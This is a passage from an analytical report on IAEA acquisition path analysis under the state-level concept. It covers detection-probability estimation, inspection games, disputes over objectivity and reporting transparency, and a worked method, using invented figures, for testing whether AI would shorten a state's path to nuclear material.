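The game requires a non-detection probability for every step, including those at undeclared sites. Listner and colleagues acknowledge that no existing model provides one for undeclared plants or imports. A hidden plant could be anywhere in a state, signs of an undeclared import could be anywhere in the world, and analysts may not know in advance which sign would be decisive.

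They still want a number because the IAEA has to divide one budget between work on declared activities and work on undeclared ones. If it can quantify the benefit of only one kind of work, it has trouble justifying what it spends on the other. They propose four approaches as a starting point for discussion.

The simplest way to estimate detection probabilities is by analogy with declared facilities. A full set of measures at a declared facility can raise the probability of detection to 90%, so analysts assume the same figure for undeclared facilities when the IAEA applies all the measures it has for them, such as open-source analysis. If it applies half the measures, they assume 45%. Listner and colleagues concede that these figures are virtually impossible to validate.

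The scaling also conflicts with the product rule used elsewhere in the model. Under that rule, if two independent, equally effective halves of the measures gave 90% together, each would give about 68% alone. For State X, the full 90% would raise the coverage of Path C from 60% to 95% just because its analysts had completed every task on a list.

The Bayesian approach starts with a prior probability that a state is carrying out some activity and updates it as information arrives. Analysts use the Physical Model for the probability of seeing each indicator if the activity exists, and ask experts for the probability of seeing it if the activity doesn't exist. They raise an alarm if the updated probability passes a threshold. A simulation of many cases then shows how often this procedure would miss a real activity.

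The difficulty is that the non-detection probability depends on the prior probability that a state is enriching uranium secretly. Suppose an indicator appears in 60% of cases where a state is doing so and in 5% of cases where it is not, and the IAEA raises an alarm when the probability of secret enrichment reaches 50%. With a prior of 10%, seeing the indicator raises the probability to 57%, so the IAEA raises an alarm and misses the 40% of secret enrichment cases in which the indicator doesn't appear. With a prior of 1%, the probability rises to only 11%, so the IAEA never raises an alarm on this evidence and the non-detection probability is 100%.

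Listner and colleagues write that equal treatment would require the same prior for every state, "although this hardly reflects reality". The other inputs are uncertain too. Reed and Feldman believe the Physical Model's ratings describe how specific an item is to one process. If so, the ratings do not give the chance that the item will appear. *Evaluating Nuclear Fuel Cycles with Incomplete Knowledge* (Stomps, 2025), a more recent Bayesian study of path analysis, describes operational capabilities and detectability as subjective and liable to change over time.

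A third possibility, the frequentist approach, is to estimate the non-detection probability from past cases by dividing the number of undetected violations by the number of all violations. Analysts could take the counts from the IAEA's yearly safeguards implementation report and other records. This approach needs no expert guesses, but Listner and colleagues point out that there are few known violations.

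The missing cases also make non-detection look rarer than it is, because analysts are less likely to include states that hid their activities well. If the record contains four violations that inspectors detected and one that came to light by other means, non-detection appears to be 20%. If three more violations never came to light, the true figure is 50%.

The process approach divides the work of information analysis into planning, collecting, processing, analysing and disseminating. Experts estimate the chance of a miss at each stage, and the total is

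*β* = 1 − (1 − *β*₁)(1 − *β*₂) … (1 − *β*₅).

If each of the five stages has a 10% chance of missing the activity, the overall chance of missing it is 41%. The IAEA can use this formula to see where better work would help most, but someone has to estimate the five probabilities, and Listner and colleagues expect that to be hard for some stages. They use the same formula for false alarms, which seems less appropriate because an analyst can correct a mistake a colleague made while collecting the information.

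None of the four approaches yields a figure that an evaluation group could defend the way it can defend a sampling plan. The process approach is the most useful for managing the work, and the Bayesian one makes its assumptions clearest. *Standardizing Acquisition Path Analysis*, by researchers at Livermore, avoids an explicit probability and instead scores a facility's "detection susceptibility", on the grounds that the IAEA has only limited control over how well its measures against undeclared activities work. Analysts can use this score to rank undeclared facilities by how exposed they are, but they cannot multiply it by the detection probability of a declared step to obtain coverage for a whole path.

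*A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization* (Ward and Schneider, 2016) presents a different inspection game, in which the inspector divides a limited budget within and between fuel cycle facilities to detect diversion or misuse. Because this game focuses on known facilities, it largely avoids the estimation problem, but it cannot determine how much to spend on looking for unknown ones.

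### Test cases

The INMM paper applies the method to an invented state with a complex civil fuel cycle and wide technical capabilities. Experts supplied the grades, costs and detection chances, and the program found 2,060 plausible paths. The researchers selected 21 paths whose ranks ranged from 1st to 1,509th. They calculated a target for each and ran the game on them.

The target detection probabilities range from 90% for the most attractive of the 21 paths to 64% for the least attractive. This range is narrow given that the attractiveness sum rises more than fivefold, from 2.33 to 12. When *b* is as low as one ninth, even an unattractive path needs a better than even chance of detection.

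The top-ranked path has a single step, the undeclared import of weapon-usable uranium, so its sum of 2.33 is also its mean grade. That is close to the worst possible grade of 3. The path ranked 1,509th has eight steps with a mean grade of 1.5. The experts considered the import harder, slower or more expensive than a typical step on the long path, but it ranked first because each additional step adds to a path's sum.

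The effectiveness result depended heavily on the assumed chance of detecting clandestine activities, so the researchers repeated the calculation for several values. For State X with *b* = 0.5, Path C breaks even when the IAEA has a 0.2 chance of detecting undeclared enrichment. If the chance is actually 0.1, coverage drops from 60% to 55% and following the path becomes worthwhile. None of the four estimation methods can distinguish 0.1 from 0.2.

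In a second test, Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues (2016), in *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, applied the model to the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme, using the text of the deal and open sources. They concluded that the model was useful for path analysis and described improvements it needed. Analysts can therefore run the method on public information about an actual country, but this test could not confirm that the ranking or the recommended inspections were right, because nobody had an independent answer to compare them with.

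Other work took the method beyond civil safeguards. *A strategic model for state compliance verification* (Listner, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2016) generalised the game to arms control and disarmament treaties. *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Allen, Dreicer and colleagues, 2015) describes a November 2014 workshop in Ispra, Italy, where specialists tried path analysis on an invented treaty under which two nuclear-armed states capped their arsenals and deployed no more than 500 warheads each.

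The participants found the Generation IV scales broadly suitable but doubted that a state would always prefer the lowest grades. A government that wanted many weapons quickly might choose a fast route, while one that wanted to build a stockpile without attracting attention might choose a slow one. Cost might matter little if the national budget already covered the facilities. The two states in the exercise already had weapons, so these doubts may apply less to a country like State X. Even so, treating less time as always more attractive assumes something about what the government wants.

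### Los Alamos's work on priorities

Los Alamos National Laboratory studied the same problem but left more of the choices to analysts. *Prioritizing Acquisition Pathways in the State Level Concept* (2012) describes its study for the US National Nuclear Security Administration on using path priorities to write state-level approaches and annual plans and allocate resources. The laboratory ranked paths by a state's capabilities and by assumed strategies for obtaining a weapon. It also considered behaviour such as transparency and cooperation, while trying to avoid subjective judgements about states.

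These aims are hard to reconcile. An analyst who assumes that one state would choose speed and another secrecy is judging each government. Applying the same set of strategies to every state would avoid this, but the ranking would then depend less on the state's own behaviour.

In *Developing State Level Approaches under the State Level Concept*, Budlong Sylvester, Boyer and colleagues (2014) tie each path's performance target to its priority. Coverage of the highest-priority paths has to meet the same standard in every state, and lower-priority paths have lower targets. The IAEA could then explain differences in inspection effort between states by the paths each one has.

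The INMM paper, which has a co-author from Los Alamos, maintains that this approach and the Jülich game share a philosophy, in which a target is the level of detection that would deter a state from taking a path. The main difference is that an analyst selects the technical objectives in the Los Alamos approach, and can move a path up the list if new information suggests it deserves attention, whereas an algorithm finds the best combination in the Jülich approach. The paper concedes that the analyst-led approach is more flexible and avoids some of the difficulty of setting parameters, but warns that another analyst might reach a different result. It leaves a comparison of the two on the same state to later work.

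### Objections to the model

Grades of 0 to 3 are ordinal. They put steps in order, but the gap between 2 and 3 may not equal the gap between 1 and 2, and averaging or adding the grades assumes the gaps are equal. If State X's experts used a scale on which enrichment scored 5 instead of 3 and the other weights stayed the same, enrichment would still be the hardest step and reprocessing the second hardest. But Path C's sum would rise to 6, and the order of the paths would change to A, B, C, even though nobody's beliefs about State X had changed.

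Averaging the grades can also hide an obstacle. A step that is quick and cheap but extremely difficult, with grades of 0, 0 and 3, has the same weight as one graded 1 on each scale. Since no grade exceeds 3, a step almost beyond a state's abilities counts as no worse than three easy ones. The IAEA's method depends on uncertain time estimates, but a scale in months has equal intervals, and an analyst can model steps that overlap.

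Adding up the weights also makes the result sensitive to how finely analysts divide the steps. If they treated conversion to metal as a separate step from reprocessing and enrichment, with a weight of 1, State X's sums would be 4, 6 and 5 for Paths A, B and C. With *b* = 1, Path B would then need 40% detection instead of 37.5%, even though State X would be doing the same work.

A further problem is that the gain is relative to the best path within one state. If every step in State X were twice as hard, all the sums would double but the gains and targets would stay the same. The method therefore requires as much coverage of the easiest path in a country with little nuclear industry as in a country with a great deal. The IAEA's path lengths avoid this problem, because a country whose paths all take many years can have lower coverage goals for all of them.

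Another difficulty is that nobody can measure most of the payoffs. The old 90% standard gives a consistent value for *b*, but the researchers do not offer a similar basis for setting *a*, *e* or *f*. Listner and colleagues say that users need to understand the model well because the parameters affect its results in very complex ways, and they proposed further case studies to test this sensitivity. Publishing results for a range of payoffs, as they did for clandestine detection, would be more informative than a single effectiveness score.

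The product rule applies only if detections are independent. For Path C with *b* = 0.5, coverage is exactly the required 60% under independence but would be 50% under full dependence, and State X would then do better to follow the path.

In *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept*, Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues (2015) argue that a formal, automatic procedure answers the general charge of arbitrariness because its results are comprehensive and non-discriminatory. The calculation does treat equal inputs equally, and listing every path guards against overlooking an unattractive one that inspectors barely cover. But experts still choose the grades, and in the INMM test the game included only about 1% of the paths. A poorly covered path among the rest could have been the state's best option.

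The most sensitive objection is that the game makes assumptions about intent. It assigns every state a gain from acquiring material and assumes that the state will break its agreement if it benefits from doing so, while the IAEA insists that path analysis involves no judgement about whether a state wants a weapon. Listner and colleagues answer that they define rationality very narrowly, to mean only that the players "care for the risks and benefits" they face. They also keep the technical grading separate from the game and always include compliance among the state's options.

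This is a reasonable defence if analysts use the game to plan for the worst case, because they can plan against a calculating violator without suspecting any particular state. The defence weakens if analysts adjust *b* for each state, for example because they think one government fears sanctions less than another. They would then be judging how a government weighs its interests, which the IAEA tries to avoid. Using the same *b* for every state avoids that judgement, but the model then cannot predict what would deter a given state.

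### Use by the IAEA

According to Stein and colleagues, the researchers built the model in response to a request under the IAEA's member state support programme, through which governments contribute research and expertise. The researchers also intended to refine it with help from IAEA experts.

IAEA staff were working differently at the time. In 2014 Nakao and colleagues described evaluation groups that followed the agency's guide and filled in assessment forms for each step. The staff had difficulties with this process, suggested ways to make the forms clearer and proposed software support. There was therefore demand for at least part of what the Jülich group offered.

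Four years later, Listner, Niemeyer and colleagues (2018) presented a first working draft of a web-based successor to their prototype in *Developing a Tool for Acquisition Path Analysis and Strategy (TAPAS)*. Several users could enter data at once, grade the steps, and calculate and display every path. The functions they listed did not include finding an equilibrium.

There is no public sign that the IAEA has adopted the game. The Pathfinder software that Vincze and colleagues describe also derives targets from paths, but it starts from coverage goals that the IAEA has set as policy, so it does not need to assign payoffs to a state. In this respect it is closer to the Los Alamos proposal that comparable paths should meet a common standard, which one of Pathfinder's authors presented in 2014.

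## Checking that the analysis is consistent, fair and open to scrutiny

A path analysis can be unsound even when state evaluation groups share coverage goals and software, because each group still decides what to enter about its state. A reviewer of the analysis of State X needs to know which facts influenced it, whether another group would have used them in the same way, and how well the result matches what State X could do.

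### Where each factor enters

Only six state-specific factors may distinguish one state from another. In 2014 the IAEA described which stages of the work each one influences.

| Factor | Stages it influences |
|---|---|
| Type of agreement and the IAEA's conclusion | Objectives, choice of measures, annual plan, evaluation of results |
| Nuclear fuel cycle and technical capabilities | Path analysis, technical objectives and their priority |
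| Capabilities of the national or regional authority | Conduct of activities, evaluation of results |
| The IAEA's ability to use particular measures | Choice of measures, annual plan |
| Cooperation between the state and the IAEA | Annual plan, conduct of activities |
| The IAEA's experience in the state | Choice of measures, annual plan, conduct of activities, evaluation of results |

Only the fuel cycle and technical capabilities supply facts for the path analysis itself.

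Cooley and Moran, in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, examine the authority's capabilities, cooperation and the IAEA's experience. They expect none of these to change the path analysis, the technical objectives or the performance targets, but these factors can change how much work inspectors need to do to meet the targets. If State X began to delay visas, Path A would still take 34 months, but the IAEA might have to schedule longer inspections.

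A reviewer can therefore compare the list of paths before and after a dispute with a government. If a path became shorter, the group should be able to point to something it learned about the state's materials, equipment or skills. An unexplained trace of plutonium would be a good reason to reconsider State X's ability to reprocess fuel, but a late report would not.

When inspectors lose access to a place, the paths stay the same but the plan may no longer work. Cooley and Moran propose a worksheet on which staff record whether inspectors can reach every region and installation and, if not, what else could meet the same objectives. If inspectors could no longer visit State X's conversion plant and had no substitute, the chance of detecting uranium diversion would fall from 0.5 to zero. By the product rule, coverage would then fall from 0.84 to 0.68 on Path B and from 0.60 to 0.20 on Path C,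 while Path A would be unaffected. If the remaining evidence is too weak, the IAEA cannot draw its usual conclusion. The IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) says this happened to one state that had previously received the broader conclusion. Mayhew's *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (2021) identifies the state as Libya, where there was a civil war and inspectors could not reach all the locations under safeguards.

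### Why the factors do not add up to a score

Cooley and Moran considered numerical measures for the factors and concluded that nobody can meaningfully quantify the general characteristics behind them. They did find that some of the elements can have performance indicators. For inspectors' access, they list 13 items, such as whether inspectors can travel to installations without delay and whether they can ship samples promptly. Assessors would give each item one of four grades:

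1. a practice worth recommending to other states;
2. a practice that allows effective and efficient safeguards;
3. a practice that makes safeguards less efficient;
4. a practice that makes safeguards less effective.

The grades are hard to combine because the ranking of states can depend on how the grades are weighted. Suppose State X has a 1 for its reports and a 3 for access, while State Y, also invented, has a 3 for reports and a 2 for access. With equal weights, State X averages 2.0 and State Y 2.5, so State X looks more cooperative. If access counts three times as much as reports, State X averages 2.5 and State Y 2.25, and the order is reversed. Cooley and Moran point out that the right weights would depend on each state's fuel cycle, and that political and cultural views would influence the choice. Inspectors also couldn't tell from a total what to do differently.

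Mayhew is more confident that the IAEA can measure cooperation, because it can record when a state files a report, answers a question or issues a visa. These views are compatible. The IAEA can tell from dates that a report was late, but not how much a late report matters compared with a refused visit. A plan should therefore contain specific findings about cooperation, each linked to a change in the planned work, and no overall grade for the state.

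### What Russia and other states objected to

The fear that the IAEA would apply these factors subjectively was central to a dispute that began at the Board's June 2012 meeting. Mayhew reconstructed the dispute from IAEA records and interviews with former diplomats and officials. When it began, the IAEA had used the term "state-level concept" for eight years without a serious challenge.

He attributes the timing to several events. In 2010 Herman Nackaerts, then head of the Department of Safeguards, called for approaches tailored more closely to each state, which led some governments to think a new practice was beginning. In 2011 the Board found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement, relying largely on intelligence from the United States. Then, in June 2012, the Board received a safeguards report that described state-specific factors and evaluation groups in more detail than the previous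 one.

Russia's delegation accused the Secretariat of applying General Conference resolutions selectively and making decisions about safeguards "behind closed doors". Other states, which Mayhew does not name, shared some of its concerns. The objections fell into four groups:

- **Legal authority.** Some states feared that the IAEA would use the state-level concept to apply additional protocol measures in countries that had no protocol.
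- **Discrimination.** Some thought that considering the capabilities of national authorities would put developing countries at a disadvantage. One state that was about to come under integrated safeguards feared it might lose its broader conclusion.
- **Subjective judgement.** Several doubted that anyone could assess cooperation objectively, and worried that the assessment would become a judgement about a state's nuclear intentions.
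- **Sources of information.** Russia asked how the IAEA would learn about a state's technical capabilities. Other delegations feared that biased information from third parties would drive safeguards.

The Secretariat added to the confusion in 2013. According to people who attended the Board meeting, one senior official said that integrated safeguards and the state-level concept were different, and another said they were the same. Tero Varjoranta, who took over the Department of Safeguards that October, spent much of the next year in consultations. The Secretariat invited written questions from all member states and organised its technical meetings around them.

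Several critics welcomed the resulting 2014 document, but Russia still objected. At the IAEA's safeguards symposium that October, Grigory Berdennikov, Russia's governor on the Board, complained that states were expected to "simply trust the Secretariat's choice of information". He warned that the Secretariat could become a supranational body that collected and analysed intelligence.

### The Secretariat's answers

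On legal authority, the IAEA replied that each state's agreement, and its additional protocol if it had one, would continue to govern what inspectors could do. The Board had delegated the implementation of these agreements to the Director General. The IAEA also said that the state-level concept did not replace an additional protocol. This answer is the easiest to check, because a reviewer who has the plan can match each measure in it to a provision in the state's agreements. A plan that included complementary access for a state without an additional protocol would fail this check.

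In response to concerns about discrimination and subjectivity, the IAEA promised to use the same procedures for all states with the same type of agreement. It said the six factors were factual and excluded political considerations. A group of outside experts had advised the Director General on using them objectively.

The IAEA also explained that it considers the capabilities of a national authority mainly to find savings, such as joint inspections. Mayhew agrees that this should reduce the burden on states, but sees a remote risk that the IAEA would be unable to reaffirm the broader conclusion for a state with a weak authority, because such a state requires more work and the agency might lack the resources for it in a particular year. Even a capable authority can help only to a limited extent. Cooley and Moran note that the authority usually belongs to the government, so the IAEA has to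 assume it would be complicit in any diversion.

The IAEA answered concerns about third-party information by saying that the overwhelming majority of its information came from states and from its own activities. It said it would review and validate the rest, and ask the state for clarification where appropriate. Mayhew considers the fear of manipulation unfounded. He points out that when the United States used falsified information to justify invading Iraq, the IAEA quickly concluded that it was not authentic.

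That episode is a good reason to trust the IAEA's independence, but it doesn't give states a way to check the agency's work. The proportion of information from each source also doesn't measure how much influence that source has. A state will not report an undeclared plant, so outside sources may matter most for the steps that are hardest to detect. Three of State X's six technical objectives concern such steps.

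A reviewer can test this influence by repeating the analysis without the disputed information. Suppose another government reports that State X has bought enrichment equipment, and the group reduces the preparation time for Path C from 66 months to 40. The path length falls from 79 months to 53, so the path changes from long-term to medium-term. If the whole change depends on a report that the IAEA has not confirmed, the group should say so in the analysis.

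The General Conference later included some of the Secretariat's assurances in its resolutions. Mayhew quotes the 2014 resolution, which states that the concept will not add rights or obligations. The IAEA reports that the 2017 resolution welcomed the clarifications and noted the Secretariat's intention to keep the Board informed. At the end of 2020, Mayhew still described the concept as a subject of debate.

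### The 2018 review and the Russian and American project

The number of state-level approaches grew quickly after the dispute. According to Mayhew, the IAEA developed approaches for 62 states in 2017 alone. The IAEA (2019) counted 130 by the end of 2018, for states holding 97% of the safeguarded nuclear material in countries with comprehensive agreements. With so many groups writing plans, it became more important that they worked in the same way.

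In response to General Conference resolutions, the IAEA reviewed the state-level approaches for states under integrated safeguards, and the Director General sent the review to the Board in 2018. Australia's representative welcomed it at the September Board meeting (Hammer 2018, *Implementation of State-level Safeguards Approaches for States under Integrated Safeguards*).

In *Implementation of Safeguards at the State level* (2019), Massimo Aparo, then head of the Department of Safeguards, and Therese Renis described the changes that followed. Mayhew quotes their lessons, which were to further develop the procedures for path analysis, make evaluation groups work more consistently, strengthen internal oversight and build better tools.

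Russian and American experts were discussing the same problems outside the IAEA. NTI and the Center for Energy and Security Studies (CENESS), a research organisation in Moscow, began a joint project in early 2019. Its results appeared in NTI's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020). Russians and Americans who had worked at the IAEA often agreed with each other and disagreed with former government officials. The co-chairs, Corey Hinderstein of NTI and Anton Khlopkov of CENESS, had expected the participants to divide by nationality.

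Berdennikov took part, and wrote a set of shared principles with Khlopkov, John Carlson and Thomas Countryman. The four accepted the state-level concept on condition that the IAEA excluded political considerations and set common objectives for states with similar agreements. They also wanted the Secretariat to describe to the Board the information behind its conclusions and defend it in open discussion. This would partly meet Berdennikov's 2014 objection, because states could question the choice of information instead of having to trust it. But the participants did not represent their governments, so the agreement does not show that Russia's official position had changed.

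For the same project, Bytchkov and Cooley, in *IAEA Safeguards System*, examined how the IAEA was applying the concept. They observed that the results of path analysis depended on each group's judgement of a state's capabilities and of how long it would need to develop missing ones. They also noted that nobody had independently assessed the effectiveness of state-level approaches, which even the states concerned do not see. They made four recommendations:

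1. develop standard methods for assessing capabilities and estimating times;
2. develop a procedure for setting performance targets;
3. explain to member states how groups evaluate information and use state-specific factors;
4. report in more detail on the performance of the IAEA and of individual states.

The procedure the IAEA finalised in 2024 addresses the first two recommendations. The other two concern what outsiders can see, and standardising the IAEA's internal work does not fulfil them.

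### Repeatable, fair and true

Arguments about whether path analysis is "objective" often combine three questions: whether two groups would reach the same result, whether the IAEA treats similar states alike, and whether the result is true. A reviewer should check each one separately, because an analysis can pass one check and fail another.

Suppose the IAEA's method added a year to every path in one region of the world. Two groups using it would agree on each path length, but countries with the same industry would receive different estimates depending on their region. A method can also treat every country alike and be wrong about each one, as in the earlier example of a standard time that was ten months too short. An expert might estimate State X's path lengths correctly, but through reasoning that nobody else could repeat.

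The IAEA could test repeatability by having two groups separately analyse the same information about a state. A reviewer would compare their lists of paths first, then the path lengths, and then the targets, since an early difference can cause all the later ones.

Simple percentages can exaggerate agreement. Suppose each group classifies the same 20 paths as 2 near-term, 14 medium-term and 4 long-term, and they agree on 16 of them, or 80%. Because most paths are medium-term, the groups would agree on many even if they assigned the classes at random. The expected agreement would be 0.1² + 0.7² + 0.2² = 0.54. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

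κ = (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.57.

The groups achieved only a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The reviewer should then look at the four disputed paths and find the first assumption on which the groups differed.

Checking that states are treated equally requires comparing them. Suppose State Y has the same agreement, safeguards conclusion and nuclear industry as State X. Their path lengths and coverage goals should match, but their inspection schedules could differ. State Y might have more inspections because its power supply is unreliable and cameras often fail there. A reviewer would list every difference between the two plans and try to link each to one of the six factors. Any unexplained difference could be a mistake or a sign of discrimination. Only the Secretariat has the documents to do this for real states, and Bytchkov and Cooley urged it to make such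 comparisons.

The revised procedure's common goals and standard times should help with both tests. Mayhew cites a 2020 report in which the IAEA said it had tested the improved procedures internally for several states. Outsiders still depend mainly on the IAEA's own account of how consistent the results are.

There is much less public evidence that the results are correct. But the IAEA could check some of its judgements about capabilities when a state brings an additional protocol into force, because the state must then declare research and manufacturing that the group previously had to infer from open sources. By comparing the declaration with its earlier analysis, the group could see which capabilities it had missed or overestimated. This check would cover only what the state declared, and would not show whether the estimated times were right.

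### What the published reports reveal

Member states cannot review each plan, so they depend on the IAEA's annual Safeguards Implementation Report to judge whether the work was good enough. Heinonen (2017), in *A return to transparent safeguards reporting*, argues that this report has become less useful. Olli Heinonen once headed the Department of Safeguards himself. He compared the reports for three years:

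| Report for | Results at inspected facilities | Reasons for shortfalls |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Separate results for quantity and timeliness goals, by type of facility | Detailed analysis, without naming the facility or country |
| 2010 | One figure for each type of facility, in each group of states | Less detail |
| 2015 | None | Less detail |

The quantity goal covered the work needed to conclude that a state had not diverted a significant quantity over a period, usually a year. The timeliness goal covered the periodic checks for an abrupt diversion. In 2000, inspectors fully met the quantity goal at 88% of the 276 facilities with direct-use material, and the timeliness goal at 85%. A reader could therefore see how often inspectors fell short of each goal.

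The report for 2010 combined the two goals. In states under integrated safeguards, the IAEA met its objectives at 151 of the 163 power reactors it evaluated, but at only 23 of 31 conversion and fuel fabrication plants. The report for 2015 gave the number of inspections at such plants in these states (139), but not whether the inspections had met their objectives.

Heinonen accepts that some of the change came from the move away from the Safeguards Criteria, on which the old goals were based, but he says internal guidelines for integrated safeguards still set minimum quantity and timeliness goals, so the IAEA could report whether it met them. He also cautions that a missed goal is not evidence of diversion. The IAEA had written in 2014 that measuring its performance and reporting it to member states would remain important. Three years after Heinonen's paper, Bytchkov and Cooley still found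 too little detail in the report for member states to judge whether safeguards had been effective in each state.

The IAEA has to protect confidential information, and a list of missed targets by country could show a government where detection was weak. Bytchkov and Cooley still favour reporting on each state, at least to other member states. The report for 2000 is a more cautious model because it explained failures without identifying the facilities. The Safeguards Implementation Report is restricted, although copies have often leaked. The public officially receives only a shorter statement with the overall conclusions.

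More detail would help only if governments could use it. Mayhew notes that many diplomatic missions in Vienna are small, and one person may cover several subjects and have little experience of the IAEA. Participants in the NTI and CENESS project therefore recommended regular technical briefings as well as fuller reports. Some proposed that the IAEA appoint a "safeguards auditor", or revive a classified technical report that it used to prepare alongside the annual one.

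Under the revised procedure, the closest equivalent to the old figures would be the share of performance targets that the IAEA met each year, grouped by type of step. This share would be more informative for diversion of declared material than for undeclared enrichment or reprocessing. For those two, the IAEA would also need to explain how it estimated the chance of detection.

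## Testing whether AI would shorten a path

To test whether artificial intelligence (AI) would shorten an acquisition path, an analyst can change the times that AI might affect and recalculate the path. The IAEA does not describe such a test in its 2024 or 2025 report, but its method provides the necessary steps, inputs and time classes.

### From a general claim to a number of months

The claim that AI will make nuclear material easier to obtain is too vague to test. An analyst can make it specific in five stages:

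1. Name the step that AI is supposed to speed up.
2. Identify the input it would affect: knowledge, equipment, infrastructure or nuclear material.
3. Ask whether the path has to wait for that input.
4. Recalculate the path length with the shorter time.
5. Check whether the path has moved to another class: near-term (two years or less), medium-term, or long-term (five years or more).

Knowledge here means everything people have to learn and work out for a step. AI could directly reduce the time this takes. Any effect on equipment or infrastructure is less direct, because someone still has to make, buy or build these, so the analyst should estimate that saving separately. Software cannot replace nuclear material, which a state must either already have or produce in an earlier step.

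The third stage often decides the result. Suppose a path of length *L* includes *k* months of knowledge work, and AI removes a share *r* of that work. If everything else has to wait for it, the new length is

*L*′ = *L* − *rk*.

If the state can do slower work at the same time, the saving is smaller and may be zero.

### Results for State X

State X needs 30 months to prepare for reprocessing. Suppose that 10 of these months go to knowledge work and 20 to building, which includes equipment, and that building cannot start until the knowledge work is finished. Preparing for enrichment takes 66 months, 26 for knowledge work and 40 for building. All figures for State X are invented.

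| Change | Path A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34, medium term | 49, medium term | 79, long term |
| Reprocessing knowledge work halved | 29, medium term | 44, medium term | 79, long term |
| Reprocessing knowledge work removed | 24, near term | 39, medium term | 79, long term |
| Enrichment knowledge work halved | 34, medium term | 49, medium term | 66, long term |
| Enrichment knowledge work removed | 34, medium term | 49, medium term | 53, medium term |
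| Preparation for target manufacture halved | 34, medium term | 49, medium term | 79, long term |

Even halving the knowledge work, a large improvement, does not move any path to another class. Path A becomes near-term only if AI removes all 10 months of its knowledge work, and Path C becomes medium-term only if AI removes more than 19 of its 26 months, or about 73%. With no knowledge work left, Path A would still take 71% of its original time and Path C 67%.

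In the last row, State X saves six months on target manufacture, but no path gets shorter because Path B still has to wait for the reprocessing plant. Someone who measured only target manufacture would see it take half as long and might wrongly conclude that State X could now obtain plutonium sooner.

Time savings on different inputs can also combine to change a path's class. Suppose State X could cut its building time by a quarter, for whatever reason. This alone would shorten Path A to 29 months and Path C to 69, so neither would change class. If State X also halved the knowledge work, Path A would take 24 months and Path C 56, and both would change class. An analyst who tested each input separately and found no change of class could miss this.

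The results also depend on the original estimates. If building the reprocessing plant took 15 months instead of 20, Path A would take 29 months without AI, and halving the knowledge work would make it near-term. If building took 21 months, Path A would stay medium-term even with no knowledge work. Halving the knowledge work shortens Path A by only 15%, which is well within the likely error of a path length. The test is therefore more useful for identifying which input matters most than for predicting a date.

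For Path B, the order of work matters as much as the size of the saving. If State X did its two preparations one after the other, halving the time for target manufacture, which had no effect before, would shorten the path from 61 months to 55 and move it from long-term to medium-term.

The bottleneck in a path can also change. On the fastest schedule for Path B, which takes 34 months, the irradiated targets are ready in month 27 and the reprocessing plant in month 30. If AI removed the 10 months of knowledge work for reprocessing, the plant would be ready in month 20, but State X would have to wait for the targets, so the path would still take 31 months. Halving the preparation for target manufacture would then save another six months, although it saved nothing when the reprocessing plant was the bottleneck. The analyst should therefore recalculate the whole schedule after each change instead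 of adding up the individual savings.

### Effects on the list and the inspection plan

Reclassifying a path could also change the choice between inspection plans. If Path C became medium-term and its coverage goal rose from 0.70 to 0.80, better detection of enrichment would no longer be enough, because it gives coverage of only 0.75. Better detection of uranium diversion, which gives 0.92, would still meet the goal.

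Path A might also need more work. If its goal rose from 0.90 to 0.95 when it became near-term, the existing coverage of 0.92 would be too low, and the group would have to do more to detect either the diversion or the reprocessing.

A path can become shorter without changing its goal. If Path A fell from 34 months to 29, State X could have the plutonium five months sooner, but its class would stay the same. The analyst should report the new length as well as the class, because inspectors would have less time to notice the preparations.

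AI could also add a path to the list. Suppose another invented country, State Z, would need 64 months to complete a reprocessing path, including 10 months of knowledge work. Under the older five-year limit, its evaluation group would leave the path out. If AI halved the knowledge work, the total would fall to 59 months and the path would become plausible. An analyst who tested only the listed paths would miss this, so the test has to start with the steps the group ruled out.

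### Studies of AI and state nuclear programmes

To apply the test to a real country, an analyst would need evidence about *r*, the share of knowledge work that AI removes. The most detailed public survey of expert opinion is in Bajema and Zarka's *Revolution or Evolution?* (2025), a study sponsored by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Over a year, they reviewed the literature, interviewed specialists, held a workshop and ran a survey of about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Between 20 and 42 people answered each of the main nuclear questions.

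The respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". It can speed up work that a state already has the people and resources to do, but it does little to make up for their absence. Bajema and Zarka consider the main barriers to nuclear weapons to be material, infrastructure and practical skills learned only through experience. They conclude that AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost and risk of a nuclear weapons programme.

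They expect AI to be of limited use to established nuclear powers, which have already refined their methods, and more useful to countries new to the work. But they also expect the largest gains to go to those with expertise and resources. Together, these expectations suggest that AI would help most in a country with a capable industry but no experience of a particular step, such as State X, which runs reactors but has never reprocessed fuel.

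A government might be slow to achieve even those gains. Bajema and Zarka point out that AI specialists and nuclear engineers rarely work in the same teams, and that bureaucracy can delay projects that need both. Good results also depend on relevant data, which may be scarce or secret. The value of *r* could therefore differ between two states that use the same AI model.

The survey is a better guide to which inputs the test should use than to what values they should take. Respondents rated how far they agreed with statements about AI and could add comments. Their answers show where they expected AI to help, but an analyst cannot convert levels of agreement into a number of months. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries, and Bajema and Zarka deliberately favoured people who advise governments. They warn that rapid progress in AI could soon outdate their assessment,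 particularly if AI becomes better at controlling robots.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, are more worried. They argue that AI could replace some of the skilled people a weapons programme needs. They also argue that general-purpose models will acquire relevant abilities even if nobody aims for them, because companies profit from models that are good at science as a whole. They note that there is little systematic research on whether language models could help a state obtain nuclear weapons.

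In one mathematical model, technologies that help a state hide a weapons programme compete with technologies that help others detect one. Each side has a capability index. The concealment index starts at 20, grows quickly, then levels off near 120. The detection index starts at 50 and rises in occasional steps. The difference between the two indices determines the chance that a secret programme goes undetected.

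The model has three scenarios for the growth of the first index. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts to develop weapons worldwide over ten years. In the last column, governments become more likely to try when detection falls far behind.

| Scenario | Initial doubling time | Undetected attempts, constant rate | Undetected attempts, rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|
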